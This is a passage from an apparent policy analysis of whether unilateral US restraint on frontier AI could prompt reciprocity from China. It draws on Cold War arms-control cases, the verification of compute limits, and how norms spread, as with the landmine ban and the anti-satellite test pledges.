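Gorbachev had much less success with an earlier attempt to go first. In July 1985, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. The Reagan administration refused. It said that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, that it could not verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests.

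Gorbachev extended the halt in Soviet nuclear testing several times anyway, and in 1986 he let American scientists install monitoring equipment near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months.

Repeatedly extending the Soviet testing halt probably weakened Gorbachev's position. Each time a deadline passed, American officials learned that they could keep testing without triggering Soviet tests. The halt had some influence on American politics, since the House of Representatives voted in 1986 to restrict testing if the Soviet Union did. The two governments opened formal talks on testing in November 1987, but a treaty banning all tests was not ready until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

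Yet in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Reagan had proposed this in 1981, but he had never asked for a halt to testing. A rival may be more likely to respond when the first mover gives it something it has been asking for. China has complained much more about American export controls than about American training runs, so easing the controls might get a warmer response than halting training runs would, though the United States would lose leverage.

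### Weapons built to be traded

A country follows the bargaining chip doctrine when it builds a weapon, or threatens to, so that it can offer to give it up. The standard example is Safeguard, a missile defense system that Nixon announced in March 1969. It survived a Senate vote that August on a 50–50 tie. After the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November, the administration told doubtful senators that cutting Safeguard would weaken the American negotiators. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each.

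In June 1968, the Soviet Union agreed to discuss missile defence within days of a Senate vote to fund Safeguard's predecessor, which is some evidence for the doctrine. But the Soviet government seemed to lose enthusiasm for its own defences around Moscow in 1969 and 1970, so it might have accepted limits anyway. The United States may not have needed Safeguard either, and Congress might never have paid for it if the administration had not described it as a bargaining chip.

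Other bargaining chips were harder to trade. In "The Bargaining Chip and SALT" (1977), Robert Bresler and Robert Gray argued that the bargaining-chip doctrine helped to get weapons funded, but that the weapons then acquired supporters who would not let negotiators give them up. A former negotiator wrote in *The bargaining chip theory*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 1982, that supporters had described virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade as a bargaining chip, and that the United States had deployed all of them in quantity. These included the long-range cruise missile, and the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 of them. Henry Kissinger had promoted cruise missiles in 1973 partly as something to trade, but then found that the Pentagon wanted to keep them.

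Building a weapon as a bargaining chip can leave a state worse off if it then declines to trade the weapon away. Around 1970, the United States began fitting several warheads to each missile and chose not to trade the advantage away. The Soviet Union copied it within about five years. Because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, Americans then worried that their land-based missiles were vulnerable. If both sides insist on equal forces, as the Americans did at SALT, each new bargaining chip also gives the rival a reason to build one.

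Safeguard is a partial exception to the former negotiator's rule because few people were attached to it, which made it easy to trade. Many scientists doubted that the system would work, and residents near some of the proposed sites had protested against its predecessor. The United States completed only one of the 12 planned sites and shut it within months.

American chip controls already have the problem that Bresler and Gray described, since many supporters of the controls would refuse to trade them for a mutual halt. A large government AI project that began as a way to get China to negotiate would have the same problem.

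NATO handled this better in 1979, when it paired a decision to deploy missiles with an offer to negotiate. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles there from 1983, and that talks could reduce the number. By announcing both together, NATO told its own voters and generals from the beginning that the missiles were negotiable. In 1981, Reagan offered to cancel them all if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of that range.

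In March 1982, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced a unilateral freeze on SS-20 missiles in the European part of his country. NATO governments dismissed it because they had no comparable missiles in place yet, so the freeze would have preserved a Soviet advantage. This time the Americans suspected the other side of using restraint to lock in a lead.

The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, despite huge protests, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. It came back in 1985, the year Gorbachev took power. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors watching. McDonnell calls the treaty the world's first agreement to dismantle an entire class of nuclear weapons.

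The Soviet Union probably would not have given up more than twice as many missiles if NATO had declined to deploy any, and this is the best evidence in the table for the deal-only view. But deployment by itself led the Soviets to walk out of the talks, and the treaty also needed a Soviet leader who wanted to cut military spending and reduce the danger of war. The process took eight years, while whoever led in AI would have to make a threat, carry it out and get an agreement within months, before the lead ran out. Carrying out the threat would also mean building up the feared capability, which could raise the risk of losing human control in a way that deploying more missiles did not.

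### A statistical test of reciprocity

Case studies tend to pick out dramatic moments, but Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, looked at how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another from 1948 to 1989. They used three events datasets, in which researchers read news reports and score each government's actions toward another from hostile to cooperative. A threat gets a low score and a trade agreement a high one.

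They analysed the scores with vector autoregression, a method that predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. If Washington becomes friendlier to Moscow in March, the method estimates whether Moscow is friendlier in April than its earlier conduct would suggest, and whether relations with China also change. This can separate reciprocity from inertia, the tendency to carry on as before.

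Goldstein and Freeman found that governments answered cooperation with cooperation, though routine also explained much of what they did. Relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". Goldstein and Freeman also studied six cooperative initiatives in detail, from Zhou Enlai's approach to the West at the Bandung conference in 1955 to Gorbachev's test moratorium and his 1986 speech in Vladivostok. They concluded that taking the initiative and then reciprocating could bring about cooperation between great powers. This supports GRIT, and it suggests that a leader should not give up at the first setback.

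Later work has been more cautious. Studies of the 1980s found that the United States became much less likely to reciprocate Soviet conciliation, which fits its response to Gorbachev's moratorium. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) used a similar analysis on 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity almost everywhere, including between bitter enemies. Some kind of response, either to the other country or to the United States, was necessary for lasting cooperation but not enough to produce it, since returning hostility is also reciprocity. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* is more encouraging. It found that pairs of countries that reciprocated had more stable cooperation than those that did not, and that they were more likely to punish a defection but also quicker to forgive it.

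The method also has a weakness. Researchers usually add up events by week, month or year, but governments do not respond on that schedule. If Moscow answers an American step in five days and Washington reacts a week later, a monthly total can combine all three moves. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, show that this can make a response look weaker or stronger than it was, or even make cooperation look like hostility. They illustrate the problem with the conflict between Israel and Gaza and do not reanalyse the superpower data, so it is unclear how much it affects Goldstein and Freeman's results.

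Even if the estimates are right, they mostly describe everyday diplomacy. A government that returns friendly speeches may still refuse to match a weapons halt.

### Which features apply to AI

Seven cases are far too few to calculate a success rate, and historians remember them partly because most of them produced results. Both arms buildups in the table ended in treaties, but cruise missiles and multiple warheads did not bring the agreements their supporters had promised during the SALT talks. There may also have been many small acts of restraint that no other state reciprocated and few people now remember.

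The effect of restraint is also hard to separate from the leader's own desire for a treaty. Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956, and Nixon backed a treaty on biological weapons when he renounced them. They might have reached a deal without showing restraint first. A president who halted AI would presumably want a treaty too, so the cases are still relevant, but they do not show that the halt itself would help bring one about.

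The states whose restraint got a good response usually gave up something they could spare. Kennedy had just finished testing, Nixon had little use for biological weapons, and by 1991 the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Europe. Gorbachev's test moratorium was probably the largest sacrifice of the five acts of restraint, since the United States kept testing throughout, and it got the least in return. This counts against the argument that a halt would persuade China because it requires such a large sacrifice. In these cases, the other side's interests seem to have mattered more than the size of the sacrifice. The United States cannot easily spare frontier AI, so a full halt would be more like Gorbachev's moratorium than Nixon's renunciation. The early steps in a graded series, such as publishing audited figures on computing, would be closer to the successful cases.

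The other side also had its own reasons to respond. Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, and in 1991 Gorbachev was worried about losing control of nuclear warheads. Beijing says it takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but it has not yet shown that it would slow AI development because of that risk.

McDonnell's study of nuclear cooperation identifies three conditions that help it last: neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders are thinking years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. The test moratorium began when American officials thought all three might hold and fell apart as they stopped believing it. AI meets the first condition poorly because both governments care a great deal about who is ahead, and the second poorly because a few months could matter so much. The right instruments could detect an atmospheric test from another continent, and satellites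 could photograph missile sites. Cheating on AI would be harder to detect because research in an ordinary data centre, like work in a biological laboratory, is harder to see from outside.

Finally, the first mover's restraint often revived an existing proposal. The proposal for a limited test ban was four years old when Khrushchev accepted it, and Britain had drafted a biological weapons treaty before Nixon renounced the weapons. Private groups have drafted AI treaties, but neither the United States nor China has proposed one. If the United States halted tomorrow, China would have no text to sign, and the two governments would have to spend the first months of the halt deciding what to negotiate.

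## Whether controls at home show that a treaty could be verified

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 ended without an agreement on inspections. Some supporters of early restraint think a country can start working on verification before it has a treaty partner. They argue that if the United States made its AI companies register their computing clusters, report their training runs and admit inspectors, it would build the tools a treaty needs and could show China that they work.

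### Five controls at home and abroad

| Control | What it measures | Use in 2026 | What changes with a rival state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of large clusters | Who owns AI chips, and where they are | A US reporting rule ended in 2025, and private researchers keep partial lists | The state can leave sites off the list |
| Reports of training runs | How much computing went into a model | EU rules rely on developers' own figures | The state can help its developers to lie |
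| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Remote checks still need engineering work | The state has the chips and the laboratories to tamper with them |
| On-site inspectors | Chips, cables and power use in a data centre | Routine at nuclear plants, while AI companies are only starting to hire outside auditors | The state decides who comes in, and fears spies |
| Protected whistleblowers | Whether insiders know of hidden work | A California law took effect in January | The state can treat informants as traitors |

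An American executive order of October 2023 made cloud providers report very large clusters, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Outside researchers can supply some of the missing information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A state could therefore hide 100,000 undeclared chips in a dozen or so ordinary-looking buildings.

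Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI work comes to need less computing, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of a treaty's verification system to fail. Regulating AI at home gives a government little practice at this search. An American company can hardly hide a large data centre from a government that can see its building permits and electricity bills, but a state that wanted to hide one would control those records.

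Reports of training runs have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. One study identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested the method on operators who were trying to fool it. A domestic regulator can accept that gap because most companies will not try to fool it, but a treaty inspector would have to assume that a state might.

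A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. A state has the laboratories to extract the key. Ansari thinks even a state could not plausibly tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a back door added during design or manufacture. That risk will grow as China makes more of its own chips, because the inspected state would then control the factory too.

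Inspection is the verification method that needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Full-time inspectors have worked at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies have accepted much less. In September, six of them signed a White House accord under which each will work with an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They have until 31 December to hire one (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anthropic has also promised to embed outside evaluators. Wagman points out that evaluators inside companies cannot tell the US government whether China is complying, or tell the Chinese government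 whether an American laboratory has carried on in secret.

Whistleblowers could reveal hidden projects that satellites miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors would risk far more than a job, so Scher also proposes anonymous channels and asylum for informants' families. Whistleblowing may become less effective over time if AI systems take over most of the research, because a secret project would then need few people who could report it.

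### What is ready and what needs years

Studies of AI verification broadly agree that methods relying on people are closest to ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. The other three use security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Nobody knows how well the human methods would work against a state, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

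The technical methods could take longer to put in place than any halt would allow. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to spread widely. Fitting secure monitoring processors to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years. Even that work would probably take longer than the American lead in AI models would last, so a government that began it only after halting would run out of time.

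Ansari also rated how well 20 mechanisms suit domestic rules and how well they suit a treaty, and the ratings differ. Cloud companies' billing records, for example, are available now and suit a domestic regulator well, but are of little use for a treaty. Metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained suit a treaty much better, but neither is ready. A government could therefore run an effective system at home without developing the methods it would most need to verify a treaty.

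Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. They conclude that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

### The seismic stations of 1986

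The closest precedent for offering inspection methods to a rival began with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group. During Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a test ban. To challenge that argument, the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 to put three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), they aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban.

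The Soviet leadership saw the political value of this. On 9 July, the Communist Party's Central Committee backed the project and ordered publicity for it, including an interview in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations (CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986)). Researchers from three American universities set up the first station the same day (Berger, Brune and colleagues' *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). They started with instruments on the surface and planned to put better ones in boreholes 300 feet deep, which could detect an explosion of a few tons at the test site. An existing treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons.

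For the American half of the exchange, the Reagan administration said that Soviet seismologists could visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring large explosions. The administration wanted better verification of the 150-kiloton limit, not a ban on testing. The Soviet side did not accept the invitation, and the council chose sites without the Soviet scientists.

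The project did affect the American debate. NRDC credited it with helping to win the House vote to restrict testing that August, though Congress dropped the measure in the autumn. NRDC had an interest in claiming influence, but its account is plausible, since influential moderates had thought the stations might mark a change in Soviet attitudes to inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted at the time that the Soviet and American governments had also agreed in principle to discuss verification shortly after Moscow approved the stations. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet test site to find out how sensitive the stations were.

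That December, the two governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure the size of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They carried out the first test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk in September. According to the official statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the experiment was meant to help them agree on how to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974 but never ratified. The treaty came into force in December 1990 with new rules for on-site measurement. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the personal contact with American physicists had mattered more than the procedures (*Lab-to-Lab*).

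This case is good evidence that rivals can test inspection methods on each other before they agree on how to use them, but weaker evidence that such trials produce the treaty their organizers want. The council hoped for a ban on all nuclear tests, and the governments ended up verifying a limit that Washington already favoured. The case also gives little support to the claim about domestic regulation. Neither country developed these methods by policing its own companies, and the argument changed because Moscow let foreign scientists in.

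Seismologists also had something definite to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. A treaty that limited chips or electricity would therefore be easier to verify than one that required AI to be safe.

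### What Britain and Norway found hard

Even friendly countries find inspections difficult when the host has secrets to protect. From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another was dismantling a warhead. They swapped roles to rehearse this in Norway in 2008 and 2009. Norway played a nuclear power called "Torland", and Britain played the inspecting country. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead's plutonium.

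Norway and the United Kingdom jointly built an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container but shows only a green or a red light. Inspectors could learn whether the declared material was there without learning anything about the weapon's design. By the end of the 2009 exercise, the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout the process. But they could not prove that it had originally been a weapon, which Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) called the "initialisation problem". AI inspectors would face a similar problem, because they might follow a declared model through every test and still not know whether it was the developer's most capable one.

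Some of the seals also peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, which gave them the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

In December 2010, the two countries held another exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norway inspecting. The hosts withheld building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. Fire and explosives rules limited what the inspectors could do. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, reports that the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not determine whether anyone could have smuggled material away. American and Chinese inspectors would face the same kinds of restriction without the goodwill that existed between Norway and Britain.

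In the 2009 exercise, Torland had invited the inspectors and had no right to inspect in return, which participants thought slightly weakened its negotiating position. When the inspectors wanted more access, they reminded their hosts of the invitation. The disadvantage shrank as the inspectors realized that other countries would judge their conduct too. If the United States opened its data centres to Chinese inspectors before a treaty, it might face the same pressure to keep opening more, but it could also cite its own example when asking China to do the same.

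### Where courts and subpoenas stop

The main objection to relying on domestic rules is that they depend on a government's power to force people to comply. An American regulator can subpoena a company's records, and a court can punish its executives for lying, but inspectors have no such power over a foreign government. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies, and independent academics or small groups. Domestic law deals fairly well with the last two. He estimates that criminal penalties might cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative. Such penalties would not work against a secret state project, because the government running it would not prosecute its own staff.

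Treaties can replace some of this legal power. Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge the host country had agreed to. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which that state can't refuse, but no member has ever done so. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could count refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The other side still couldn't force an inspection, but it would know to consider restarting its own programme.

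Supporters of domestic controls reply that inspectors can practise at home and then share what they learn. That seems right for the physical work of inspection. An American team that had counted chips in 50 data centres would know how long a visit takes, which cables matter and how companies hide things. It could also test its own system by having one group hide a training run while another looked for it. Beijing would learn more from such a trial than from a year of honest reports by cooperative companies, especially if Chinese scientists helped to design it.

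Practice at home would do less to ease the host's fear of being spied on. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring takes, but not what a country loses by letting a rival look inside. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this loss is why arms control is rare. Information barriers could reduce it. For instance, Scher proposes that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations. But each government would have to trust that system, and the Chinese are unlikely to trust one that the Americans built alone.

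### Monitoring without a halt

Almost none of this work requires a halt. The United States could register clusters, train inspectors, pay whistleblowers and test monitoring devices while its companies continued to build stronger models. Companies would lose some commercial privacy, but the country would keep its lead. The work could also make a later treaty last longer by lowering the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, halving that cost adds about a year to the pause that can be sustained.

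The same model is a reason to do the work while the United States still has more compute than China. If China had as much compute but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the United States halted. Gan calculates that deterring China from cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The nuclear cases mostly support the same conclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union were both testing by 1988, and they still carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. But the first seismic stations were installed during the Soviet moratorium, which may have made Moscow more willing to accept them because there were no Soviet explosions for the Americans to measure. A company that had stopped training new models might likewise have less to hide from inspectors, though it would still have to protect its existing models.

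A halt would also test whether inspectors can confirm that chips are not training anything, which ordinary monitoring does not test. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require countries to switch chips off wherever inspectors could not be sure, and to let inspectors keep checking that the chips stayed off. This is simple to verify but expensive, because the chips could not serve customers. Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise, which is to divide the chips into small groups and restrict the connections between them, so that each group can run existing models but cannot join efficiently in a large training run. The United States could try both methods on a single data centre for a few months, with Chinese observers, while the rest of its industry carried on.

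## Whether restraint by early movers becomes a norm

Even if an American halt didn't persuade China directly, other countries might copy it. If enough of them did, building ever stronger AI could start to seem irresponsible, and China would face disapproval from many governments rather than just a demand from the United States.

### How a norm spreads

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group think they ought to follow. Political scientists often describe the spread of norms between states as a life cycle. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the cycle into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

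A norm emerges when people with strong views about right conduct, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined to protect the wounded. His campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention.

Once enough states have adopted the norm to reach a tipping point, others adopt it quickly in a cascade, often without pressure from their own citizens. Governments that already follow the norm praise those that join and criticise or punish those that do not. Leaders also want their states to look legitimate and to belong, and they want to think well of themselves.

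Finally, states internalise the norm, following it without debate. Few people now argue about whether women should vote, but that norm took more than 80 years to reach a tipping point after the first women's rights convention in 1848. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest two conditions for a norm to tip. Tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and the adopters have to include some critical states, meaning states the norm needs to achieve its purpose. A country that never made or used landmines would not be critical to a landmine ban. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody can explain why norms tip or predict when one will, so the one-third figure only describes some past cases.

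If a third of the United Nations' 193 members, about 65 countries, banned frontier models but had none of their own, the ban would change very little about what anyone builds. The United States and China are both critical, because either could build superintelligence alone. The model therefore predicts that a ban adopted only by other countries would stall. An American halt would bring in one of the two critical states, but the norm would not achieve its purpose until China joined too.

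A norm can spread rapidly without every critical state joining, as the landmine ban did without the United States. Each country that gives up mines saves lives, even if others keep theirs. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, a norm of AI restraint that 190 countries followed might do little more than delay the disaster.

### The landmine ban

Several governments restricted anti-personnel mines before a treaty banned them. The United States suspended exports in 1992, and in December 1993 the UN General Assembly asked other countries to do the same. In March 1995, Belgium became the first country to ban the mines outright. Canada stopped making, exporting and using them in January 1996.

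UN talks had meanwhile produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users would not. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada avoided the need for unanimity. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and ended the conference by inviting them back in 14 months to sign a complete ban. About 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported the ban by May 1997. Britain and France, which both produced mines, decided to support it in mid-1997. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, and it came into force on 1 March 1999.

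The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States mostly behaved as if it had. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it produced no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Finnemore and Sikkink saw an early sign of the norm's influence in the 1990s, when American officials felt obliged to explain why they still needed mines in Korea.

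Opposition from the great powers may even have helped. Petrova, who studied the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that when campaigners and a few leading states are promoting a norm, it can take off because great powers oppose it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the ban under much more strain. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again.

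Ukraine could not legally withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty during a war, so in July 2025 it declared that it had suspended the treaty, which is not allowed either. That December, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographic limits on American use of mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new mine use and production to casualties in 2025, when at least 6,929 people were killed or injured, the most since 2020.

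*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) recounts that the five countries that left the mine ban treaty had joined between 2003 and 2012, well after the cascade. They gave up mines when they expected peace, and left the treaty when Russia, which had never given up its own, became a threat. The norm has not collapsed, since Norway, which also borders Russia, is still a member, and the treaty had 162 parties in June 2026. But a government that adopts an AI norm mainly for the sake of its reputation may drop it once a rival's AI looks dangerous.

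### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the seven people on the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct tests that destroy satellites with missiles launched from the Earth's surface or the air. She attached no conditions but urged other countries to make the same commitment.

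This resembles an American AI halt more closely than the landmine ban does, because a leading military power went first and wanted its rivals to follow. Its allies followed fairly quickly. Canada made the pledge in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). All 27 members of the European Union later made the same commitment (European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*). The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) reports that 37 countries had followed the United States by January 2025.

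In December 2022, the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites in such tests, only the United States voted in favor, while Russia and China voted against and India abstained.

Voting for the resolution was much easier than making the pledge. Only 38 countries, including the United States, have pledged, which is about a fifth of the UN's members and well short of a third. That number has hardly changed since late 2024, and the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* still put it at about three dozen in October 2026.

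The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the country benefits greatly from less debris because it depends heavily on satellites, and that it had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a dedicated weapon of this type. The pledge covers only destructive tests, so the United States can keep developing such weapons and could use them in a war. Its missile defence interceptors can hit satellites anyway, as one did in 2008.

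Russia and China prefer a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would block the interceptors the United States plans to put there under its Golden Dome missile defence programme. In October 2004, Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in space. The Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) counts 37 countries that had made this promise by October 2025, almost exactly as many as had made the American promise. It also notes that the Soviet Union put more than a dozen weapons in space between 1963 and 1982. In September 2026, the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit.

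Each side has therefore promoted a norm that mostly restrains the other. If the United States halted training, China might respond similarly by proposing a rule against cutting countries off from chips, and it could probably find plenty of supporters among countries that want chips.

The United States also promotes its own norm less actively than it once did. In July 2026, its delegate to a UN working group listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them. Congress has never written the pledge into law, so any president could drop it.

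In an older and narrower case, the other side did reciprocate. In 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as others held back. In 1985, Congress barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The following year, Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. Neither side needed dozens of other countries to join, but American restraint depended on a Congress that disagreed with the president.

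### Four conditions, and how AI compares

Restraint by early movers seems most likely to spread when the weapon has little military value, violations are easy to see, users can be shamed, and some states that have the weapon support the norm.

| Condition | Landmines | Destructive anti-satellite tests | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low military value | Seemed low until the war in Ukraine | Low, since other tests and simulations can replace them | Both leading governments think the value is very high |
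| Visible violations | Mines leave victims and contaminated land | Debris is trackable, and nobody disputes who fired | Training can look like ordinary computing |
| Stigma | Strong, because mines maim civilians | Some, because debris threatens everyone's satellites | Weak so far |
| Support from holders | Britain and France, but not the United States, Russia or China | The United States, but not Russia, China or India | Neither the United States nor China |

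AI differs most from earlier cases of restraint in its military value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that states gain almost nothing from destroying a satellite in a test. Nixon's advisers likewise saw little military value in biological weapons before he renounced them in 1969. Governments expect AI to become more useful with each generation, so they would be increasingly tempted to abandon a norm against it. A norm would be easier to establish for something neither side wants, such as letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control that decision, but their agreement does nothing to slow frontier research.

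Governments can only condemn conduct they know about. A company that trained a stronger model in secret would face no criticism until it released the model or someone leaked the news. A norm against stronger models might therefore stop companies from selling them but not governments from using them in secret.

Stigma is more likely to develop over time. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the link between cause and harm is short. The link between a training run and a catastrophe is long and disputed, and the resulting model may help millions of people before it harms anyone.

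A norm against an activity can grow stronger as the activity's harm to other people becomes clearer. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against alcohol never won wide acceptance. Norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger once people understood that drinking could harm unborn children and that second-hand smoke could harm others. Similarly, an AI accident that injured bystanders might do more to create a stigma than an American halt would.

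Norms also tend to be more effective when their wording is clear and specific. A norm against destroying satellites with missiles is clear because everyone can tell when it has been broken. A limit on the computing used in a training run would come closer to that clarity than a norm of "pacing."

An American halt would give the norm the support of one of the two leading AI powers, whereas one of the four countries that had tested anti-satellite missiles supported the norm against testing them. It might also make the norm look American, which would not help persuade China. China wants the UN to lead on AI governance and presents itself as a responsible power there. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their international standing to embrace new norms most eagerly. If China's leaders care about their reputation among developing countries, criticism from Brazil or Indonesia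 might influence them more than criticism from Washington's allies.

This is a reason for middle powers to start the norm, as Canada and its partners did with landmines, and for the United States to join later. Middle powers would give up little by passing such laws, so the laws would be weak evidence of commitment, but they could establish what the norm forbids. An American halt would then be harder to dismiss as a scheme to preserve the American lead.

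### Whether a norm needs the rival

Supporters of early restraint can reply that a norm could be useful even if it did not persuade China's government, because it could change what allies, suppliers and scientists are willing to do. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments, for instance, might restrict supplies to frontier projects more readily if they thought such projects were wrong as well as strategically dangerous.

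Scientists could bring the norm into government-controlled institutions. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how ecologists shaped the clean-up of the Mediterranean by persuading governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded people. AI researchers could try something similar in laboratories and ministries, and some Chinese scientists have already signed joint statements with Western ones. AI companies can also copy one another's safety policies without waiting for a treaty.

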